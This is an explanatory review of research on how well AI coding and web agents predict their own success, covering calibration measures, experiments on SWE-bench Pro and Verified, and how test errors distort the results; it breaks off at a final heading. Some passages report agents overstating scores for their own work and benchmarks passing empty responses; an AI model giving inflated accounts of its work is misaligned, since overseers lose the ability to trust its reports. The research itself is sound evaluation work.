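# Calibration of AI agents' success predictions when success is clear and when it is a matter of judgment

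## What it means for an agent to predict its success well

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps. It calls tools such as a code editor, a shell or a web browser, reads what they return, and chooses its next action. Someone who delegates a task to an agent can ask for its success prediction, or confidence, which is the probability it states that its attempt will succeed. Researchers compare these predictions with outcomes over many attempts. They usually look first at calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 70% of the attempts to which it gives a 70% chance of success.

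Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe a software engineer who wants a coding agent to fix an error in an authentication service. Before starting, the agent puts the chance of success at 72%. A second agent, monitoring the work, gives 78%. Once the patch is complete, one reviewing agent gives 92% and another, told to look for problems, gives 85%, but the patch fails.

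If an agent gives itself a 72% chance of success on a task and then fails, the prediction may still have been good, because an agent that succeeds on 72 of 100 comparable tasks also fails on 28. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so we need a collection of attempts to judge how good the agent's predictions are.

### What the probability refers to

Kaddour and colleagues write the success prediction as a conditional probability, P(IS), short for "probability that I succeed":

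$$P(\mathrm{IS}) = P(\mathrm{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I})$$

Here $M$ is the underlying model, $t$ is the task, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the information available when the agent is asked to predict. In their experiments, one agent predicts and another attempts the task, but both run on the same model.

The information available to the predicting agent changes as the work goes on. Before the attempt, it has the task description and can read the code repository, but it cannot run code or edit files. During the attempt, it sees the steps taken so far; Kaddour and colleagues asked for a prediction after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it sees the finished patch applied to the repository. It never sees the results of the tests that determine whether the patch succeeds.

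As an agent gets more information, its predictions should fall for attempts that are going wrong and rise for those that are going well, but their average should not rise. At every stage, a calibrated agent's average prediction over a large set of attempts equals the fraction that succeed. If the average rises between the start and finish of the same attempts, the predictions from at least one stage are miscalibrated.

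The chance that the whole attempt will succeed is easy to confuse with the chance that the current step is correct. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains agents to predict whether the whole attempt will succeed, arguing that "correct step" has no clear meaning because a long task has many valid routes. Multiplying the step probabilities does not reliably give the probability for the whole attempt. Ten steps at 0.95 each would give about 0.60 if their errors were independent, but each step builds on the agent's earlier output. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that calibration at every step does not guarantee calibration for the whole attempt.

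An agent's chance of success is different from the chance that the task is possible at all. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) separates feasibility, which depends on the task and its environment, from success, which also depends on the agent. If only five records ever existed, no agent can recover eleven. Recovering all five may be feasible, but a particular agent could still fail to do it.

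### The measures, with one example

Suppose an agent makes twenty attempts at a task. It predicts a 0.9 probability of success for ten of them, and five of those succeed. It predicts 0.6 for the other ten, and three succeed. Here $c_i$ is the prediction on attempt $i$, $y_i$ is its label (1 for success, 0 for failure), and $n$ is the number of attempts.

**Calibration.** Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition in common use, for classifiers. Carried over to agents, it requires that

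$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The example agent is miscalibrated at both confidence values it uses. Its success rate is 0.5 when it predicts 0.9, and 0.3 when it predicts 0.6. A reliability diagram plots success rate against confidence, and calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal.

**Overconfidence** is the mean prediction minus the success rate:

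$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$$

The mean prediction is 0.75 and eight of twenty attempts succeed, so overconfidence is 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35, or 35 percentage points. Errors in opposite directions cancel. An agent that predicted 0.9 for ten attempts and 0.1 for another ten, and succeeded at five of each, would have an overconfidence of zero.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** avoids the cancelling. It sorts the predictions into bins $B_m$, often ten of equal width, and averages the absolute gap in each, weighted by the bin's size:

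$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{success rate}(B_m) - \text{mean confidence}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

The gaps are 0.4 and 0.3, each with half the attempts, so ECE is 0.35. This equals the overconfidence here only because the predictions in both groups are too high. ECE also depends on sample size. If each bin holds ten attempts, an agent whose predictions of 0.5 are exactly right will still show an average gap of about 0.12. Pooling can also hide overconfidence. Lin and colleagues missed it when they averaged over whole attempts of up to 50 steps, but saw it when they looked at the later steps separately.

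**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between prediction and label:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

In the 0.9 group, five successes add 0.01 each and five failures add 0.81 each, for a total of 4.10. In the 0.6 group, three successes add 0.16 each and seven failures add 0.36 each, for a total of 3.00. Dividing the combined 7.10 by twenty attempts gives a Brier score of 0.355. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score for rain forecasts. His original version, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of the modern 0 to 1.

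Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything but what they believed, and the formula achieves this. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected score for a prediction $c$ is $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$, which is lowest at $c = p$. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination: how well the predictions separate successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with half credit for ties:

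$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

With $n_1 = 8$ successes and $n_0 = 12$ failures, there are 96 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher prediction in 35 pairs, and the predictions tie in 46. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (35 + 23)/96, or about 0.60, a little better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

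AUROC is harder to interpret when an agent makes a prediction at every step. Hathidara points out that a step from a successful attempt can rank above a step from a failed one because the task was easy, the attempt was going well, or the attempt was near its end. Comparing predictions made at the same step in different attempts at the same task removes the effects of task difficulty and step position.

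### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

The same twenty attempts, with the same eight successes, can carry very different sets of predictions:

| Predictions | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as above | 35 points | 0.35 | 0.355 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 for every attempt | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 in place of 0.9, 0.3 in place of 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
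| 0.99 for each success, 0.95 for each failure | 57 points | 0.57 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

An agent that succeeds 40% of the time and predicts 0.4 for every attempt is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help anyone choose which attempts to check. Brier saw the same thing in ten rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell them apart would do best by predicting 0.3 each time, which scores 0.42 on Brier's scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 because most of them gave high probabilities when it rained and low ones when it didn't.

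The last row shows the reverse. A cut-off at 0.97 would separate the successes from the failures perfectly, but anyone who took the 0.95 at face value would accept twelve failed attempts. Real agents show a weaker form of this pattern. In tests of three prompting methods, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found stated confidence useful for ranking but consistently higher than the success rate, so users would have to correct it before reading it as a probability.

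Such a correction, called recalibration, replaces each stated value with the success rate that went with it in earlier attempts. The third row shows the example agent after recalibration. ECE falls to zero, but AUROC stays the same because the order of the predictions hasn't changed. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell the groups apart. Before recalibration, the agent's score is 0.355. Miscalibration adds 0.125 to that score, while the agent's slight ability to tell the groups apart lowers it by only 0.01. Recalibration needs labels from earlier attempts, though, and these are hard to get for much of the work people give agents.

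### What every measure takes for granted

All of these formulas use the label $y_i$, which assumes that someone fixed the success criterion before the agent made its prediction, that the outcome can be observed, and that the label does not depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

Public forecasting sites have worked under similar rules for years. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers to leave little room for discretion in deciding the answer, strongly discourage changes to a question once forecasting has opened, and do not let writers declare the answers to their own questions. They also include a "Clairvoyance Test", credited to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" would be hard for a clairvoyant to answer definitively, so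 the guidelines suggest replacing it with several testable questions, such as ones about GDP rankings.

The assumption about the agent's own account matters more for agents than for weather forecasters, who do not produce the outcomes they predict. Suppose the twenty-attempt agent declares every task done, and an evaluator accepts its word. The recorded success rate becomes 100%, and an agent that was overconfident by 35 points now looks underconfident by 25. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) guards against this in a benchmark of research agents by having a separate evaluation agent compute each score on held-out data, with a standard evaluator and none of the research agent's code. Chen and colleagues found that an agent's success can also be overstated because of the software around it. In one condition, a simple check counted correct refusals on 53 of 64 impossible tasks, but the surrounding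 program had written all 53 refusals.

Even an independent label can be wrong. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) use the term "outcome validity" for the requirement that a positive result really indicates success. They found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and every formula above would count those passes as successes.

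### Three ways in which ground truth becomes unclear

Tetlock's clairvoyant is also useful for telling apart three problems that often go under the one name of "subjectivity".

*The criterion is underspecified.* Suppose a client asks an agent only to make a report "more professional". Even someone who could see the finished report could not say whether the agent succeeded, because nobody has settled what would count as success. The agent's prediction has to account for uncertainty about both how the request will be read and whether its work will satisfy that reading. If it has a 90% chance of success under a lenient reading and 30% under a strict one, and the two readings are equally likely, 60% is a sensible prediction. An evaluator who always applies the strict reading will record 30 percentage points of overconfidence, though the agent may have judged its own abilities correctly. For some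 tasks of this sort, where requirements conflict or leave too much open, the correct response in Chen and colleagues' benchmark is to stop and point out the ambiguity.

*The outcome exists but nobody observes it.* Suppose an agent submits an order on a website and the page freezes. The clairvoyant knows whether the order went through, but the evaluator has no label for the attempt. Dropping such attempts from the sample can distort the result, because outcomes are seldom missing at random. If evaluators learn of failures through complaints while successes go unreported, the labelled attempts will contain too many failures.

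*Competent raters disagree.* Ten editors read a short story with the same instructions, and six would publish it. The clairvoyant can foresee all ten verdicts, but they don't add up to one correct answer. If the majority vote decides the outcome, the story counts as a success, and a prediction of 0.6 counts as too low even though it exactly matches the share of editors who would publish. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on a language task, predictions that reproduced the raters' vote shares exactly still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25 against the majority label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that corrections fitted to majority votes can make predictions look better calibrated while making them match the raters less well.

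These problems need different remedies. Writing down a criterion doesn't help when nobody can trace the order, and asking ten more editors may only confirm that editors disagree.

### Where common kinds of work fall

Kaddour and colleagues, whose own experiments cover only coding, suggest a range from objective to subjective success criteria. Coding sits at one end because tests pass or fail. Web navigation comes next, with outcomes that are only partly observable, then scientific work, which they describe as lacking clear ground truth entirely, and finally creative work, where they think calibration itself becomes ill-defined. The order is reasonable as a first sort, but it treats three separate problems as one scale:

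| Work | Is the criterion specified? | Can anyone observe the outcome? | Do competent raters agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix with unit tests | Yes, as far as the tests cover the request | Yes, by running the tests | Seldom an issue |
| Task on a website | Usually, if the request is concrete | Often only in the site's own records | Mostly |
| Research | Yes for a score on held-out data, hardly for "an important finding" | At once for the score, perhaps after years for a hypothesis | Less so as the claim grows broader |
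| Creative writing | Length and format yes, quality no | Yes, the whole text is there to read | Often not |

Creative work has the most visible outcome of the four fields, but its criterion and raters are less reliable. Web tasks are nearly the opposite, with a clearer criterion and a less visible outcome, and a web agent with access to the site's database can be as easy to score as a coding agent. The agents in *Automating ML for Science* are scored on an ordinary held-out test set, so it is too strong to say that research lacks ground truth entirely. "Objective" and "subjective" are the two ends of a range, and tasks within a single field usually fall at different points on it.

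A single task can also combine clear criteria with matters of judgment. Suppose an agent must train a model on a hospital's data, upload the results to the hospital's portal, and write a summary that doctors will find useful. A test set can measure the model's performance and the portal's records can confirm the upload, but only doctors can judge the summary. If success requires all three, a failed upload means the task failed, however good the summary is. If the model and the upload both pass, success still depends on the doctors' judgment, and they may disagree.

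## How overconfident agents are when tests decide

Most measurements of agents' success predictions come from coding, because tests can determine whether a patch succeeds without human judgment. Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real code repositories, and ran GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on them. The average task needs 107 lines of changes across about four files. Separate agents using the same model predicted the outcome at each stage.

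| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual success rate** | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After, reviewing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

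Nearly every average prediction was above the model's success rate. Reviewers who saw the finished patch were overconfident by 34 to 55 percentage points. Gemini's predictions before starting averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary with the difficulty of the task.

The errors were also mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the predictions for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%. Always predicting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, and lower is better. The three models all did worse, scoring between 0.26 and 0.77, whether they made their predictions before the attempt, after it, or after it with instructions to look for bugs.

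In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found overconfidence on much shorter tasks too. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python problems, and separately had them attempt the problems. The prompt warned that failing a problem after claiming to be able to solve it would be a very serious mistake. Every model still predicted more successes than it achieved. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning for this experiment because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before predicting whether it could, so the results may not carry over to models that reason before they answer.

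### Can the predictions pick out the failures?

Recalibration could bring these predictions down, but they help a user decide which patches to check only if they are higher for successes than for failures. Kaddour and colleagues found only weak evidence that they were. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, with the 95% confidence intervals they report:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
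|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| After, reviewing the patch | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| After, told to look for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Of these intervals, only the one for Claude looking for bugs is entirely above 0.5. The intervals are wide because each model had only 22 to 35 successes to compare with its failures.

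All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the attempt than when reviewing the finished patch, even though the reviewer had more information. None of the three differences is statistically significant, however. Even if the models' results were independent, all three differences would point in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time, and such agreement is more likely here because the models attempted the same tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case that fits this explanation, an agent had to add a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the predicting agent gave a 45% chance of success and pointed out that the exact name of a setting would be hard to know without outside documentation. The reviewer saw tidy code and gave 82%, but the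 patch failed.

Results are somewhat better in larger samples. Barkan and colleagues tested models on 1,140 Python problems, and before attempting them, most of the models ranked the problems by their likelihood of solving them better than chance. Some failures can also be predicted from an agent's past attempts, even when its stated confidence gives little warning of them. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) uses records of these attempts to estimate an agent's chance of success. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, this method averaged an AUROC of 0.86 across four models, against 0.72 for stated confidence. On SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier set of repository tasks than SWE-bench Pro, it reached 0.775 to 0.846.

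### Confidence while the work is under way

Users could stop failing attempts early if an agent's predicted chance of success fell as an attempt went wrong. In the SWE-bench Pro experiment, predictions fell during successful and failed attempts alike. Confidence dropped in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's, and at each checkpoint the average for attempts that would succeed was within 5 points of the average for those that would fail. Claude's confidence fell further in successful attempts (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). Gemini's predictions separated successes from failures somewhat better, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 a quarter of the way through to 0.64 at the halfway point.

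Barkan and colleagues found that confidence moved the other way during a task in several of the models they tested. They gave ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 70 tool calls per task. Each agent estimated its own chance of success after every call and again after submitting. The researchers told the agents that accurate predictions mattered more than success at the task.

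All ten models were overconfident, and every Claude Sonnet model became more so as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' ability to tell successes from failures, measured by AUROC, improved in the early steps because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve. Their confidence then rose more slowly on tasks they would fail, and their AUROC ended up lower than it had started. When the agents reconsidered their submitted work, several Sonnet models recovered much of that ability. Reasoning models predicted no better than the others, and sometimes worse, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to do better.

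The two experiments disagree most clearly about Claude: Opus 4.5's predictions fell from 58% to 17% during the work, while the Sonnet models' predictions rose. The models and tasks differ, but so do three parts of the method that could affect the direction:

- Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent that was reading a record of the work.
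- The separate agent had instructions to look for signs of confusion. The working agent got a reminder of how many tool calls it had left.
- When an agent submitted early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last prediction forward to the remaining steps. Their later averages therefore include many finished attempts, while the 75% checkpoint on SWE-bench Pro includes none.

The last difference may matter a good deal. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude's average estimate was 17% three quarters of the way through and 61% once there was a complete patch to review, while the actual success rate was 27% throughout. Work may simply look more likely to succeed once it is finished, whatever its quality. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask both the working agent and an outside reader for an estimate at the same step of the same attempt.

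### Learning from earlier failures

An agent that keeps failing could lower its predicted chance of success without retraining. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of nine programming contracts. A model could decline a contract or accept it, gaining $1 for a correct solution and losing $1 for a wrong one. It could see earlier contracts and their results, and was instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

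Half the contracts were solvable, so a model would break even on average if it accepted all of them or declined all of them. To make money, it had to accept more solvable contracts than unsolvable ones. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose because it had begun to decline the ones it rated lowest. It hadn't become better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many it accepted and made almost nothing.

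Every model's average prediction stayed above 50%, even after repeated failures. Barkan and colleagues found that these inflated predictions affected which contracts the models accepted. Their choices depended closely on their stated chance of success and were roughly rational if that number was taken as true. The contracts came only from problems that every model had solved or every model had failed, so the results are less informative about problems in between, where success is harder to predict.

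### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also had the reviewer look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving a probability, instead of judging whether the patch was correct (last row of the first table). Overconfidence fell by 13 to 15 points in all three models. ECE, the average gap between confidence and success rate, fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Each review took about twice as many steps and cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

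Looking for bugs sometimes made the prediction more accurate. One patch was meant to make a library catalogue return a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success because the one-line change followed the pattern of the surrounding code. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% because a later function would leave the identifier out of the response, and the patch did fail.

The average improvement is harder to interpret. When most patches fail, lowering every prediction by the same amount improves calibration even if the reviewer has noticed nothing new. If the reviewer is finding real bugs, its predictions should fall further for patches that fail than for patches that pass. Kaddour and colleagues compared the two:

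| Average drop in prediction | Patches that passed | Patches that failed | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

The new instructions lowered GPT's success predictions about equally for successful and failed tasks. They lowered Gemini's and Claude's predictions more for failed tasks, as expected if the reviewer was finding real faults, but with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance.

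If all the predictions are too high by a similar amount, recalibration can correct them without a second review. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary reviews, fitting an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to observed success. ECE fell to 0.01, compared with 0.30 with the bug-finding prompt.

This supports their conclusion that the prompt added no useful information for GPT, but 0.01 is probably too low to expect on new tasks. They do not report fitting the curve on one set of tasks and testing it on another. Even an agent that correctly gave 35% to each of 100 new attempts would show a gap of about 4 points on average, just from luck in how many succeeded. Platt scaling would leave AUROC unchanged, at 0.58 for GPT, like the recalibration in the twenty-attempt example.

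Combining predictions involves a similar trade-off. Taking the lower of the predictions made before and after the attempt cut GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32. Taking the higher one gave GPT its best AUROC, 0.68, but raised its overconfidence to 44 points.

### When the answer is the model's own

A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models a multiple-choice question with one of its four possible answers and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They tested the same answer in the model's own part of the conversation, as if the model had just given it, and in the user's message.

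Six open models gave higher confidence to answers in their own part of the conversation than to answers in the user's part. The average difference was 18 points when they stated a percentage and 27 points when they chose from a scale of "very low" to "very high". For stated percentages, the difference was under 2 points for the larger Llama 3.1 model but 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model. GPT-5.2 also favored answers in its own part, by 11 points for percentages and 22 for the verbal scale. These results do not fit a simple expectation that models flatter their users, since agreement with the user would have raised confidence in the user's answers.

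Moving the answer into the user's message is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence, but some remains. Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was about 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and still 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's, depending on how Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence.

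All of this concerns questions with short answers, whereas an agent produces a patch over many steps. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* offers a related explanation for agents, which is that once an agent has committed to an action, it tends to justify that action instead of criticising it. Both ideas could help explain why the Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. Neither can fully explain overconfidence, because Gemini predicted 99% success before there was any work to justify.

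Kaddour and colleagues tested directly for favouritism by having GPT and Gemini review their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks. Both reviewers gave GPT's patches a higher chance of success, by about 20 points. GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 91% for GPT's patches and 72% for its own. GPT was also the more successful model on the full set of tasks, so a difference in the patches could explain these results without any favouritism. Both reviewers were overconfident whichever model had written the code.

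### Newer models

The models in these experiments have since been replaced, and some evidence suggests that calibration has improved. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and file handling, and on the τ-bench airline tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. After each task, the agent rated its confidence.

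Recent models were noticeably better calibrated on both benchmarks, particularly the Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that calibration may have improved because developers trained for it. Higher success rates could also explain some of the improvement. If an agent always predicts a 90% chance of success and its success rate rises from 40% to 80%, its overconfidence falls from 50 percentage points to 10, even though it still can't tell which attempts will fail. This would fit the results on GAIA. It is also a reason not to compare overconfidence on GAIA directly with that on SWE-bench Pro, where most attempts failed.

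Even newer agents have estimated scores for their own work on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write a new version that behaves the same way. Estimating a score from 0 to 100 is different from predicting success, because an agent can expect to pass 80% of the tests and still be sure that its program is incomplete.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20% on average, and gave high estimates even for failed work. Of the two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, sometimes putting them in the mid-90s when the true score was below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10%. It estimated 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

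Claude's apparent shift from overconfident to modest in one generation may be partly due to a change in the question. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got the question as part of the original task, with an instruction to judge by their own "sense of effort", which could mean how hard they had tried. Opus 5 and Sol got a separate message after they had finished, asking how well they had done. A follow-up like that may suggest that something is wrong with the work.

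Opus 5 and Sol got the same question, so its wording can't explain why they differed. Their actual scores may explain part of the difference. Opus 5 scored 96.8% overall and Sol 82%, so Opus 5 had little room to overestimate its score. Opus 5 did overestimate on one especially hard program, where both agents predicted about 70% but Opus 5 scored 7% and Sol 14.5%.

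## How errors in the tests change the measured overconfidence

The coding results so far count every patch that passes the tests as a success, but a patch can pass without doing what the user asked for, or fail despite doing it. Both errors change the measured success rate, and therefore how overconfident the agent appears when evaluators compare that rate with its predictions.

### From the true success rate to the measured one

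Let $p$ be the true success rate. Let $a$ be the rate of wrong passes, which is the share of failed attempts that the tests pass. Let $b$ be the rate of wrong failures, which is the share of successful attempts that the tests fail. The measured success rate $p'$ adds the successes that the tests accept to the failures that they let through:

$$p' = p(1 - b) + (1 - p)a$$

Suppose half of an agent's attempts succeed, and the tests wrongly pass 5% of the failed attempts ($a = 0.05$) and wrongly fail 10% of the successful ones ($b = 0.10$). The measured success rate is 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475. If the agent's average prediction is 0.80, its true overconfidence is 30 percentage points, but the evaluator measures 32.5.

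The size and direction of this error depend on how often the agent succeeds. With these values of $a$ and $b$, the two mistakes cancel out for an agent that succeeds on a third of its attempts. An agent that succeeds more often looks more overconfident than it is, because the tests wrongly fail more of its attempts than they wrongly pass, and the opposite happens for an agent that succeeds less often. The tests can therefore distort a comparison between a strong agent and a weak one.

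Errors in the tests make even a perfectly calibrated agent look miscalibrated. The tests pass 81.5% of the attempts it gives a 90% chance of success, so it appears overconfident. They pass 13.5% of the attempts it gives a 10% chance, so it appears underconfident. If it makes half its predictions at each value, its measured ECE is 0.06 instead of zero.

AUROC falls too, because some successes are now among the recorded failures and the reverse. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, give a general result from which the size of the fall follows:

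$$\text{AUROC}' = 0.5 + (\pi - \pi')(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of recorded passes that are true successes, and $\pi'$ is the share of recorded failures that are true successes. In the example, they are about 0.95 and 0.10, so AUROC's distance above chance shrinks by about 15%. The calibrated agent's AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.84.

Running more attempts does not help. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, derive the same relation for human raters who make mistakes, and point out that a larger sample generally leaves the bias in place. An evaluator who knows both error rates can remove it from the success rate by solving the first equation for $p$:

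$$p = \frac{p' - a}{1 - a - b}$$

With the numbers above, this gives (0.475 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.5. But evaluators seldom know the error rates. Hanada and Futami estimate them from the pattern of agreement among three or more raters, or from two raters when the predictions divide the cases into groups with different success rates. Both methods need raters whose mistakes are independent given the true answer. That would be hard to arrange for coding, because extra tests and human reviewers often rely on the same reference solution.

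Recalibrating on wrong labels can make calibration worse. Hanada and Futami used classifiers trained on four public datasets and simulated raters who sometimes gave the wrong label. On mortgage data, recalibrating the predictions to the raters' labels raised the average ECE against the true labels from 0.064 to 0.114. With labels corrected for the raters' estimated error rates, the same method lowered it to 0.008. The Platt scaling of GPT's reviews on SWE-bench Pro carries the same risk, because it fitted the predictions to the test results, including any mistaken ones.

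### When the agent and the tests miss the same mistake

These formulas assume that, among attempts with the same true outcome, the tests are equally likely to err whatever the agent's confidence. This may not hold in coding, because the agent and the tests can both miss a mistake that is hard to see. Wrong passes would then be concentrated among the most confident predictions.

For example, the agent with twenty attempts predicted 0.9 for ten of them, and five of those ten failed. If weak tests wrongly pass two of the five failures and make no other errors, measured overconfidence falls from 35 points to 25 and AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The agent scores better on both measures, although its predictions and its work have not changed.

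The risk is greatest when the tests and the patch come from the same reading of the request. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a tool generated tests from the task descriptions. Among the patches that passed these tests, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's hidden evaluation. After the models used the generated tests to revise their patches, more patches passed, but the shares of passing patches that failed the hidden evaluation rose to 25% and 36%. An agent that treated passing the generated tests as proof of success would be overconfident by about that many percentage points on those patches.

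### Which mistakes coding tests make

Audits of SWE-bench Verified have found both kinds of error, but each audit could find mainly the kind it set out to look for.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for incorrect patches that had passed the original tests. They added tests for code that those tests didn't reach, then wrote plausible but incorrect patches and added tests that caught them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place.

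If all the new verdicts are right, the original tests wrongly passed 16.6% of this agent's attempts. That is 44% of the 37.8% that truly failed, so $a$ can be much larger than the share of passes that are wrong. Overconfidence measured with the original tests would be 16.6 percentage points too low.

Stricter tests can also contain errors. Wu and colleagues report that, before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS team checked the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests tied to details of the reference solution. The team revised or removed them, but a score of 62.2% is still only an estimate.

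Other audits found fewer wrong patches that passed, or found that reviewers often couldn't tell whether a patch was correct. *PatchDiff*, an audit that Wu and colleagues also review, ran all the available developer tests on 877 passing patches, and 68 of the patches failed. On new inputs, 260 patches behaved differently from the reference solutions. Reviewers examined 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an older manual check of an agent running on GPT-4, in which 12.75% of 251 patches were wrong but passed.

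Some errors come from the software that reads the test results. In another audit that Wu and colleagues cover, correcting that software alone changed the verdicts on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified. Human review is also imperfect. In one assessment of 189 patches from older repair programs, 35 professional developers gave five judgments per patch, and all five agreed on only 118 patches.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI advised developers to move to SWE-bench Pro. Its audit covered 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. The website Useful Machines reports that OpenAI found material problems in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% can't be applied to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose the 138 for being hard to pass.

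### What the audits mean for the SWE-bench Pro results

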